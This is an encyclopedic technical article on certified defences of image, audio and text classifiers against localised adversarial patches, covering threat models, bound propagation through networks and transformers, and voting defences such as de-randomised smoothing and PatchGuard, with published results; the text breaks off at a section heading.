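# Certified robustness to localised adversarial changes in images, audio, text and other sequences

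## What a localised change is and what a certificate promises

Certified robustness to localised adversarial changes is a field of machine-learning security that studies how to defend classifiers, programs that assign a label to an image, a recording, a text or a file. The attacker controls one bounded part of the input and can put anything there. Researchers look for defences with a proof that, for a given input, nothing the attacker puts there can make the defended classifier return a wrong label. A weaker proof guarantees only that the attacker cannot cause a wrong label without setting off an alarm.

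The usual example of a localised change is an altered road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. A sign classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car.

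Attackers can also change a small part of other kinds of input and leave the rest as it was. They can overwrite half a second of a recording, insert a sentence into a message before it reaches a spam filter, or write a block of bytes into an unused part of a program before a malware scanner reads it.

### The threat model

A threat model is the exact set of changes the attacker may make, and a certificate covers nothing outside it. Write x for the original input, with values xᵢ (pixels, sound samples, words or bytes), and 𝓡 for the collection of regions from which the attacker may pick one. The permitted altered inputs are

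A(x) = { x′ : for some region P in 𝓡, x′ᵢ = xᵢ at every position i outside P }.

Inside P, the new values can be any valid values. Papers on images usually write this with masks, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) do in *MRCert*. If P is a grid with ones inside the region and zeros outside, J is a grid of ones, and ⊙ is multiplication position by position, then x′ = (J − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z for an arbitrary image z. A(x) also contains the original x, because the attacker may change nothing.

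For images, 𝓡 is normally the set of all squares of one size. An image of m × m pixels has (m − n + 1)² positions for an n × n square, so a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image has 784 positions, which is a manageable number. The number of possible contents is far larger. The patch's 25 colour pixels hold 75 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10¹⁸⁰ possible patches per position. The attacker knows the model and the defence in full and may study both before choosing a position and contents.

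A guarantee for squares also covers any smaller or irregular change that fits inside one of them, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. It covers several stickers spread over a sign only if one permitted square is large enough to hold them all.

Most research on adversarial examples has used a different threat model, in which every value may change but only slightly. The attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the norm measures the size of the change. For p = 2 it is the square root of the summed squared changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest single change. A patch can far exceed such a bound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 42 × 42 colour patch can have an ℓ2 size of √(42 · 42 · 3), or about 73, while norm-bounded certificates for photographs usually cover sizes around 1.

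Sparse changes are more similar to patches. The attacker may change any ρ positions, so an n × n patch is the special case in which the ρ = n² positions form a square. A certificate against sparse changes therefore covers patches, but it also has to cover many changes that no patch can make. On a 28 × 28 image, there are 576 places for a 5 × 5 square and about 10⁴⁷ ways to scatter 25 pixels. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An existing sparse method certified 8.04% of the test images against 5 × 5 patches at the best setting they tried, while their method, built for contiguous squares, certified 52.83%.

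### Certificates and the accuracies they yield

Let f be the base classifier, the ordinary model that a defence queries on altered copies of the input, and let D be the defended model built around it. A certified recovery defence comes with a test c that anyone can run on an input. If c(x) is true, then D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in A(x). However, c(x) may be false even when no harmful change exists.

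Certified detection is a weaker guarantee than recovery. D may return an alarm instead of a label, and the certificate guarantees that for every x′ in A(x) the output is either the correct label y or the alarm. An attacker can still make the system useless by setting off the alarm every time. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) prefer recovery for this reason in *PatchCleanser*, giving the example of a driverless car that has no human to hand over to. "Certified detection" sometimes means the converse, that every flagged input is adversarial. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) contrasts earlier work that proved this with its own guarantee, that the defence refuses every adversarial input within the budget. This stronger refusal leads to false alarms on clean inputs.

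Two accuracies summarise a defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that D labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that D labels correctly and that also have a certificate.

Suppose a recovery defence is tested on 100 photographs of road signs. It labels 90 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The test c succeeds on 58, but D labels three of those wrongly and would do so whatever the attacker did, so certified accuracy is 55%. An attack on the 90 correctly labelled photographs then finds a harmful patch for 20 of them, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A detection defence on the same photographs might raise a false alarm on 8 of the 90 and certify 75. Its clean accuracy is then 82%, and its certified accuracy of 75% is no improvement on the recovery defence's 55%, because it counts a weaker guarantee.

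Published clean performance figures for detection defences need some care, because some do not count false alarms as errors. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* and found three defences that reported clean performance this way. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines clean accuracy on the base model alone, so alarms do not affect it.

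Nobody in the example measured true robustness, the share of photographs for which D(x′) = y holds for every x′ in A(x). An attack can only show that a photograph fails this condition. If it finds no harmful patch, a better search still might, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness. A valid proof never covers an input that has a harmful change, but nearly all practical certification methods are conservative and fail to certify some inputs that have none. Exact methods exist for norm-bounded changes, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that none had scaled past networks with about 100,000 internal values. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound, and true robustness for the 100 photographs is somewhere from 55% to 70%. True robustness can never exceed clean accuracy, since A(x) includes the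 unaltered photograph.

Real gaps can be much wider. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) put the PatchCleanser defence around a normally trained network and tested it on 2,000 images of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. Clean accuracy was 96.1%, accuracy under attack was 74.6% and certified accuracy was 4.8%. True robustness could in principle be anywhere in the 70-point range between the last two figures, but the upper end looks doubtful because the team optimised each patch against the undefended network at one random position. An attacker who chose the position and targeted the defence itself would probably do better.

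Certified accuracy is also measured on a labelled test set. The operator of a deployed system does not know the correct label, and an attacker may already have altered the image. Xiang and colleagues therefore present their figure as an estimate of how the defence would perform in use, without a guarantee for any single image the system receives. Later work introduced certificates computed on a received input.

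### Why researchers wanted proofs

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can make an effective patch without knowing the scene in which it will be used. They optimised one patch over many photographs, with random positions, rotations and scales, to raise the expected log-probability of a chosen class. VGG16, a standard image network, classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch lying on the table as a sticker, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was in plain view, but this matters little where no person checks the inputs. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small changes was insufficient.

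A few weeks later, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used smaller patches in *LaVAN*. Their patches were squares of 42 × 42 pixels on images of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area, and were kept off the main object. When they restricted the patch to valid pixel values and pasted it into the bottom right corner of 100 new images, the network stopped predicting the original label in 78.9% of cases. They also computed gradients to trace which pixels the network's output depended on, and sometimes the patch hardly stood out.

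That last finding was a problem for the defences then appearing, which tried to locate the patch and clean it up before classification. Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, finds dense clusters of pixels that strongly influence the output and blanks them. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) uses only the image. Adversarial patches tend to contain abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, so the method measures these jumps, finds the 15 × 15 pixel blocks where the average is high, and dims each pixel there in proportion to its jump. In the reported results on ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs, 42 × 42 patches cut the accuracy of an undefended network from 75.61% to 11.00%. With smoothing, accuracy was 70.90% under attack and 71.05% without an attack.

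Chiang and colleagues opened their 2020 paper by repeating these experiments with two attackers. One optimised the patch as if there were no defence, and the other took the defence into account. For smoothing, the second attacker simply included the dimming step when computing gradients. The blanking step in watermarking has no useful gradient, so the attacker treated it as doing nothing on the way back through the computation, a known trick called backward pass differentiable approximation. These were the accuracies on ImageNet:

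| Patch (pixels) | Smoothing, attacker ignores it | Smoothing, attacker accounts for it | Watermarking, attacker ignores it | Watermarking, attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attackers in this test were also weak, since they could place patches only in the corners. Naseer and colleagues had tested their method against one adaptive attack, the backward-pass trick, and found it the most resistant of those they compared, but a different adaptive attack defeated it. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that watermarking relies on a heuristic to find the patch, so any attack that fools the heuristic could defeat the defence.

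A proof over all of A(x) does not depend on which attacks are already known. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) reports that attackers were using diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make patches that blend into the scene. A certificate from 2020 still holds against such a patch, provided that the patch fits the permitted region. Chiang and colleagues produced the first such certificate by bounding the values that each layer of a network can take.

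### Randomised smoothing

Another source of certificates was randomised smoothing, which researchers had developed for norm-bounded changes. The base classifier labels many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class under this noise and p_B an upper bound on that of every other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label stays the same for every change with ℓ2 size below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates them from samples. This makes the certificate probabilistic, with a small chance of error that the user fixes in advance.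 On ImageNet their classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3, which is far below the ℓ2 size of 73 that a patch can reach. Levine and Feizi kept the vote but, instead of adding noise, blanked everything except one block or band of the image in each copy. An image 28 pixels wide has only 28 positions for a vertical band, against some 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 separate pixels, so the base classifier can label every copy. The certificate is therefore deterministic, with no chance of error from sampling.

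### Four properties of image patches

Certificates for patches on images depend on four properties of the setting that are easy to overlook because they seem to hold automatically for images.

The definition of A(x), and any count of how many bands or blocks a patch can touch, depends on the input having a fixed length. A 32 × 32 image is still 32 × 32 after the attack, and pixel 500 of the altered image corresponds to pixel 500 of the original. Inserting five words into a sentence changes its length and shifts every later word by five places, so a position-by-position comparison finds changes almost everywhere from the insertion onwards.

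The defender knows the size of the patch or an upper limit on it. Xiang and colleagues assume a "conservative estimation" of the size, and the guarantee does not hold for a larger patch. The limit is in pixels, but as the 2023 survey points out, a physical sticker may take up more of the image as a vehicle approaches it.

A patch attack changes no pixels outside the patch. Let m be a mask with zeros where it hides the image and ones elsewhere. If m hides the whole changed region, then the original image x and the patched image x′ satisfy x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m. The base classifier must therefore give both masked images the same label, whatever the attacker wrote under the mask. Much of the later theory builds on this equation, which must hold exactly. A shadow cast by a sticker, or image compression that smears the sticker's edge into neighbouring pixels, falls outside the threat model unless the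 permitted region is large enough to include it.

Recovery assumes that the label survives when part of the image is hidden. If two inputs x and z have different correct labels and some input w lies in both A(x) and A(z), no defence can certify recovery of the correct label for both, because D(w) would have to equal both labels. Two otherwise identical photographs of a 30 and an 80 sign are such a pair if a patch can cover the digits. Some methods fail well before that limit. In the road-sign experiments of Saxena and colleagues, a small network trained in the normal way had an error rate of about 3% when a mask covered the border of the image and 50–59% when it covered the centre, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. The patch was 5 pixels wide and the masks were 9, so each mask hid more than three times the area that the attacker could change.

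## Bounding every layer of the network, 2019-2021

The first patch certificate, from Chiang and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation, which researchers developed in 2018 for small changes spread over a whole image. The verifier sets a lower and an upper limit on every input value, then uses these to compute limits for the values in each layer in turn, up to the class scores. If the lower limit on the predicted class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no input within the starting limits can change the label.

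### Carrying the limits through a layer

A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b a list of constants. Let c hold the midpoints of the input intervals and r their half-widths. The output intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because uncertainty in an input widens the output interval whether its weight is positive or negative. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both limits of each interval.

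Suppose a network has two inputs, one layer and two class scores:

A = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.4)

B = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.3)

The first input is a pixel outside the patch, with value 0.8. The second is under the patch and can be anything from 0 to 1. The midpoints are therefore 0.8 and 0.5, and the half-widths are 0 and 0.5. Before the ReLU, A has midpoint 1.45 and half-width 0.25, so it runs from 1.2 to 1.7. B has midpoint 0.25 and half-width 0.75, so it runs from −0.5 to 1.0, and the ReLU raises its lower limit to 0. Since A is at least 1.2 and B is at most 1.0, A wins by at least 0.2 whatever value the attacker gives the second pixel.

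A's true smallest lead is 0.7, at x₂ = 1, where the scores are 1.7 and 1.0. The verifier computed only 0.2 because it combined A's lowest score, at x₂ = 0, with B's highest, at x₂ = 1, and no single image has both. If the constant in A were −0.7 instead of −0.4, the computed lead would be −0.1 and there would be no certificate, although A would still win by at least 0.4.

Chiang and colleagues avoid this loss in the last layer, which normally has no ReLU, by subtracting the scores before computing bounds. Without its ReLUs, the example gives A − B = 1.7 − x₂, which has a minimum of exactly 0.7. The loss remains in earlier layers, which still pass on separate intervals.

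### From intervals to patches

For a patch at a known position, the starting limits allow each pixel inside the patch any value from 0 to 1 and hold each pixel outside at its exact value. The verifier must check each position separately, since limits wide enough for all positions at once would free every pixel in the image. Any image the attacker can make fits the limits for at least one position, so if the predicted class keeps its lead under the limits for every position, the label cannot change. A 32 × 32 image with a 5 × 5 patch needs 784 checks, one for each position.

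Sparse changes need only one set of bounds. No pixel's value can change by more than 1, so an attacker who changes ρ pixels can shift a first-layer value by at most the sum of its ρ largest absolute weights. The bounds for later layers are computed as before. On MNIST, this method certified 90.8% of the images against changes to four scattered pixels, almost as many as the 91.5% certified against a 2 × 2 patch.

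The bounds are usually too loose on a normally trained network, so Chiang and colleagues trained on the bounds. Their loss function penalises small worst-case leads, and the intervals start at zero width and grow during training. Checking every patch position for every training image takes a lot of computation, so they tried two shortcuts. One draws a few positions at random, and the other trains a second network to predict which positions give the smallest leads and picks from those. Neither shortcut weakens the certificate, because the final test still checks every position.

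The results below are for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs on all patch positions used four graphics processors, and the other runs used one.

| Network | Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | All | 34.0% | 25.0% | 18.6 hours |
| Four convolutional layers | 10 random | 38.4% | 21.9% | 1 hour |
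| Four convolutional layers | 10 guided | 36.1% | 23.0% | about 4 hours |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 20 random | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 hours |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 20 guided | 47.6% | 29.6% | 23.8 hours |
| Five wide convolutional layers | All | not trained | not trained | about 360 hours |

The shortcuts helped mainly by making the larger network practical. Guided choice helped the smaller network a little, but on the larger one random choice did slightly better and took less time.

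The best certified accuracy was 30.3%, from a classifier that got fewer than half of the unaltered images right. The same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of about 89%, presumably with normal training. Certified accuracy was close to accuracy under attack, however. Three smaller networks averaged 24.9% certified and 29.1% under attack, with a clean accuracy of 33.9%. Training had produced networks that interval bounds describe fairly well but that classify poorly. The same year, Levine and Feizi used de-randomised smoothing, the vote over bands or blocks, to certify 57.6% with a clean accuracy of 83.8%, though the interval method stayed ahead on MNIST.

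### Why depth makes the bounds loose

Each layer can repeat the mistake in the two-input example, and the errors multiply. Suppose a layer replaces two values u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Applying it twice gives back u and v, so ten such layers in a row return the original values. But if both values start with intervals of equal width, each layer makes the computed intervals √2 times wider. After ten layers they are 32 times too wide, because the intervals don't record that both values came from the same u and v.

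Chiang and colleagues wrote that their defence was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Two obstacles are the depth of the network and the number of patch positions to check. A 42 × 42 patch has 33,489 possible positions on a 224 × 224 pixel image.

### Linear bounds for recurrent networks

Depth is harder to avoid with sequences. A recurrent network processes one frame at a time, which may be a word, a slice of sound or a strip of an image, and carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one frame to the next. With hidden state aₖ and frame xₖ, the simplest version computes aₖ = σ(Waₖ₋₁ + Uxₖ + b), where W and U are weights, b is a bias and σ is an S-shaped curve. In a 14-frame input, information from the first frame therefore passes through this step 14 times before it reaches the output.

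*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guaranteed bounds for such networks. It replaced the constant limits with linear ones. If the input to σ lies in a known interval, two straight lines can enclose the curve there. The verifier starts at a class score and works back, substituting the lines for the curves, until the score lies between two linear functions of the input frames. It adds up all the weights on each input before taking the worst case, so the ten layers above would cancel as they should.

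The last step has a closed form. If a frame may move by at most ε in the ℓp norm, a linear function with weights λ on that frame changes by at most ε‖λ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The verifier then searches for the largest ε at which the predicted class still scores highest. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden state keeps, are harder to bound because they multiply uncertain quantities, as in σ(v) · tanh(z). The product forms a curved surface that must be enclosed between two planes, which Ko and colleagues found by gradient descent.

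Longer sequences still loosened the bounds. Ko and colleagues cut MNIST digits into 4, 7 or 14 frames and allowed changes to every frame. For a simple recurrent network with 32 hidden units, the average certified ℓ2 radius per frame was 0.203 with 4 frames, 0.105 with 7 and 0.049 with 14. An attack needed changes about 7, 10 and 15 times as large as these radii, respectively.

They also let one frame change while keeping the others fixed. This confines the change to one place, as a patch does, but limits its magnitude, a restriction that a patch attacker does not face. For text, the limit is a distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. A replacement word is covered only if its embedding lies within the certified radius of the original word's embedding.

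### Transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended linear bounds to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For each position in the input, an attention layer computes a score for every other position and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their contents. Each score is a sum of products of two numbers, and a change to one word can affect both numbers in a product.

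Suppose x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a plane below the product:

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y

In the same way, (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives a plane above it:

xy ≤ u_y x + lₓ y − lₓ u_y

Shi and colleagues used these planes to bound the attention scores, and similarly bounded the division that turns scores into weights. They tested small transformers that label reviews as positive or negative. For each position in a sentence, they computed how far the word's embedding could move without changing the label, and searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that did change it. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for ten sentences from Yelp, a collection of customer reviews.

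| Transformer layers | Radius from plain intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Plain interval bounds become about 1,400 times looser when a second layer is added, and another 300 times looser with a third. Linear bounds do far better, but at three layers they still certify only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Shi and colleagues also simplified the networks by removing part of the normalisation step to tighten the bounds, and left out large pretrained models such as BERT because they were too hard to verify tightly.

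The last column matters more for localised changes. In these sentences, replacing a single word could change the label. A certificate against arbitrary replacement at those positions would therefore be false, however tight the bounds. Certifying robustness there would require changing the network or how a defence uses it, as most later certificates for word edits do.

DeepT, a verifier from 2021, achieved tighter verification by writing each internal value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared noise symbols, so that two values which depend on the same input still vary together. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes two of the techniques behind DeepT's speed and precision: reducing the number of symbols, and using the fact that attention weights sum to one.

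Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, revisited the planes that bound a product. The inequality (uₓ − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a second upper plane, xy ≤ l_y x + uₓ y − uₓ l_y, and any weighted average of the two upper planes is also valid. Shi and colleagues always used the first plane, whereas Liu and colleagues let an optimiser choose the weights for each product. For six-layer networks, this certified single-word radii up to 3.6 times as large, but the average time on one set of film reviews rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

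Some of the looseness comes from handling each operation separately. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that such methods add up worst cases that may be unable to occur together, which affects the part of the bound that grows with the square of the perturbation. Treating the operations in one attention head jointly gave bounds that were typically 4 to 20 times tighter on the heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The paper also shows how to compute the exact worst case when a token (a word or part of one) may be replaced by any entry on a given list. Such a replacement is much closer to a patch attack, but the result is for a single head, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144.

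### Speech

A speech classifier normally converts the waveform into the strength of different frequencies over time before the network processes it, so the verifier has to bound the output of that conversion too. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built bounds for these steps into a verifier called PROVER and were the first to study certified speech classification with recurrent networks.

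To bound a curved surface in an LSTM with a plane, PROVER samples points on the surface and minimises their total gap to the plane. The plane could still cut through the surface between the samples, which would invalidate the proof, so PROVER checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary. It fits the upper and lower planes independently. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits both at once, mainly by minimising the volume between them. Over a rectangle, that volume is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at its centre, so it can be calculated without sampling.

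The gain was large on MNIST digits cut into four frames. With pixel changes of up to 0.012, the new method verified 83% of the images and PROVER 45%. With seven frames the figures fell to 53% and 14%. On speech there was little difference:

| Recordings | Size of change | PROVER | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech Commands (35 words) | −100 dB | 44% | 46% |
| Google Speech Commands (35 words) | −80 dB | 3% | 3% |
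| Free Spoken Digit Dataset | −90 dB | 86% | 88% |
| Free Spoken Digit Dataset | −80 dB | 70% | 72% |

These changes may affect the whole recording, but they are extremely faint. Work on adversarial audio usually compares the largest change with the loudest point of the recording. If the decibel figures in the table are measured this way, the largest change listed, at −80 dB, is one ten-thousandth of that peak. An attacker who overwrites half a second at the speaker's own volume makes a change of around 0 dB, which is about 10,000 times larger.

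## Voting over small parts of the input, 2020-2025

Voting defences avoid layer-by-layer bounds by keeping the patch out of most of the computation. They cut the input into many small fragments, the base classifier labels each fragment separately, and the most common label is the answer. A small patch overlaps only some of the fragments, so it can change only some of the votes. The certificate relies only on this limit on changed votes, so the base classifier can be a deep network that nobody knows how to verify. De-randomised smoothing, from Levine and Feizi, works this way, and later voting defences use versions of its proof.

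### The voting rule

The fragments are usually vertical strips of the image, each b pixels wide, with everything else blanked out. One strip starts at every pixel column, and a strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image w pixels wide has w strips. Let n_c(x) be the number of fragments of x that the base classifier labels c, and let Δ be the largest number of fragments that any permitted patch can touch. The defence certifies class c if

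n_c(x) > n_d(x) + 2Δ for every other class d.

To prove that this is enough, take any altered image x′ in A(x). A fragment that the patch does not touch is identical in x and x′, so the base classifier gives it the same label. At most Δ votes can therefore change. Class c loses at most Δ votes and class d gains at most Δ, so

n_c(x′) − n_d(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − n_d(x) − 2Δ > 0.

Class c still has the most votes, whatever the patch contains. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so a lead of exactly 2Δ over any class with a higher index is enough.

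An m × m patch covers pixel columns i to i + m − 1 for some i. A strip of width b that starts at column j ends at j + b − 1, so it touches the patch exactly when j lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1. That range contains m + b − 1 starting positions, and the number is the same if strips wrap around the edge of the image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 strips. If the strips are 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5 × 5, the attacker can touch 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the top class needs a lead of more than 16 votes. If only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 25 of the 32. An ImageNet photograph is usually 224 pixels wide, which gives 224 strips. If the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 32 × 32, the attacker can touch 50 of them, so the lead must exceed 100 votes and the winner of a two-way vote needs at least 163 of the 224.

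Labelling every strip of a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 runs of the base classifier, against 10,000 to 100,000 for the usual sampled version of randomised smoothing. Exact counting also certifies more images. The sampled certificate is based on an estimate of the top class's share of the vote and allows for all other votes going to a single rival, so with 8 of 32 strips exposed, that share must be above 75%. If the top class has 20 votes and no other class has more than three, the exact rule certifies the image, because the lead is at least 17 and 8 strips can reduce it by at most 16. The sampled rule can't certify it, because 20 votes are only 62.5% of the total. On a CIFAR-10 validation set, Levine and Feizi certified 57.4% of images by exact counting and 50.4% by sampling, using the best strip width for each.

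### Choosing the fragments

Wider strips give the base classifier more to work with but expose more votes to the patch. These validation results are for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10:

| Strip width (pixels) | Lead needed, out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | more than 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | more than 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | more than 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

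Even at a width of 11, where a certificate requires nearly all the votes to agree, 45% of the images were certified. Levine and Feizi chose a width of 4, which gave the 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy on their test set. The best width hardly depended on the size of the patch, so one trained network can be used for several patch sizes.

The base classifier may also abstain. In the version used for the table, a strip votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, which may be one class, several or none. The proof still holds because each strip adds at most one vote to any class. Abstention raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, because many strips are entirely black and would otherwise vote at random. On CIFAR-10 the gain was less than one percentage point.

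Square blocks are the main alternative to strips. A block of side b can start at any pixel, and an m × m patch touches (m + b − 1)² of them. The best blocks on CIFAR-10 were 12 pixels wide, so a 5 × 5 patch touched 256 of the 1,024 blocks. These blocks certified 56.1% of the validation images, slightly fewer than strips did, and took about 28 times as long.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used images 299 pixels wide, strips 25 pixels wide and patches of 42 × 42 pixels, each of which touches 66 strips. They certified 13.9% of the images. Their clean accuracy was 44.6%, compared with about 76% for a standard network.

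Nothing in the proof is specific to images. Researchers have since applied the vote to blocks of bytes in files and to segments of audio.

### Local votes inside one network

Running the base classifier hundreds of times per image is slow. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, can produce all the votes in one run if each of its internal features depends on only a small area. Features in ordinary networks depend on much larger areas. ResNet-50, for example, has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) placed patches covering 3% of the pixels on ImageNet photographs and computed a label from each local feature of ResNet-50. The share of wrong local labels rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network's final label was wrong for 99.9% of the images.

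BagNet, a 2019 variant of ResNet-50, replaces many 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not mix neighbouring positions. One version has a receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels and produces a 26 × 26 grid of local scores for each class. With receptive fields of width r spaced s pixels apart, an m × m patch can affect at most ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉ grid positions in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here r is 17 and s is 8, so a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 positions.

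That count alone does not certify robustness, because BagNet averages the local scores and a single score can be very large. In Xiang and colleagues' attacks, the patches produced extremely large local scores for the wrong class. A defence must therefore combine the scores in a way that limits the effect of 36 corrupted positions.

Clipped BagNet, which Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, limits each local score separately. It replaces a score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. One corrupted position can therefore add at most 2 to a rival class's lead over the true class, by giving the true class −1 and the rival 1. If the patch affects k positions and the top class leads by more than 2k on the unaffected ones, no patch there can change the label. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, this certified 7.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the pixels,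 with a clean accuracy of 49.5%. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, it certified 9.3%. Other published comparisons give 16.2% for the same setting. Both CIFAR-10 figures are far below the 56% to 58% that strip voting certifies.

### Removing the strongest evidence

PatchGuard deletes suspicious local scores instead of limiting them. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero and finds the window of grid positions with the highest total. The window is as large as the area that a patch can affect. PatchGuard deletes the scores in this window and adds up the rest, then returns the class with the highest remaining total.

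The proof uses the fact that this remaining total is the smallest that deleting any one window could leave. Let W be the window that the patch controls. For a wrong class, the total can't exceed the evidence outside W, because deleting W would leave exactly that amount and the attacker cannot change it. For the true class, raising a score under the patch never lowers any possible remainder, so the attacker does best by setting all those scores to zero. The true class's total is then at least its evidence outside W minus the strongest window of that evidence. If this lower limit is above the upper limit for every wrong class, for every possible W, the patch cannot change the label.

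PatchGuard therefore limits what an attacker can do, because it deletes large scores for a wrong class, and small ones have little effect. It deletes a window for every class even when there is no patch, but clean images usually have enough evidence left to be classified correctly. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, deleting an 8 × 8 window of local scores lowered BagNet's average accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.7%.

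On the full ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against 2% patches, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. Its improvement over Clipped BagNet came partly from masking and partly from training that took the certification rule into account. With conventional training, it certified 13.3%. One image took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 388 for voting over strips. PatchGuard can also mask votes from strips, which worked better than BagNet on CIFAR-10 and certified 57.7% of images.

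A variant deletes the window only if it holds more than a share T of the class's total evidence. The published theorem covers this variant, but its proof still assumes, wrongly, that the attacker lowers the true class's total most by setting its scores under the patch to zero. Suppose that T is 0.5, the positions lie in a row, a window covers two of them, and ten positions outside the patch each hold evidence of 1 for the true class. If the attacker sets the rest to zero, no window holds more than 2 of the 10, so nothing is deleted and the true class keeps 10. If the attacker instead writes 20 into the patched position next to an untouched one, the window over that pair holds 21 of 30, the defence deletes it, and the true class keeps only 9. A rival class with evidence of 4.9 in one window away from the patch can add another 4.9 under the patch and reach 9.8 without having a window deleted.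 The published check compares 9.8 with 10 and issues a certificate, yet the rival class wins if a patch can produce these scores in the network. PatchGuard's main results use T = 0 and are not affected.

A version of PatchGuard built for one patch size also certifies nothing against larger patches, and Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) call the guarantee brittle for this reason in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. A defender can choose a larger window in advance. On ImageNette, sizing the window for 4.5% patches instead of 1% patches lowered certified accuracy against 1% patches only from 89.0% to 86.0%.

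### Training for the margin and counting by position

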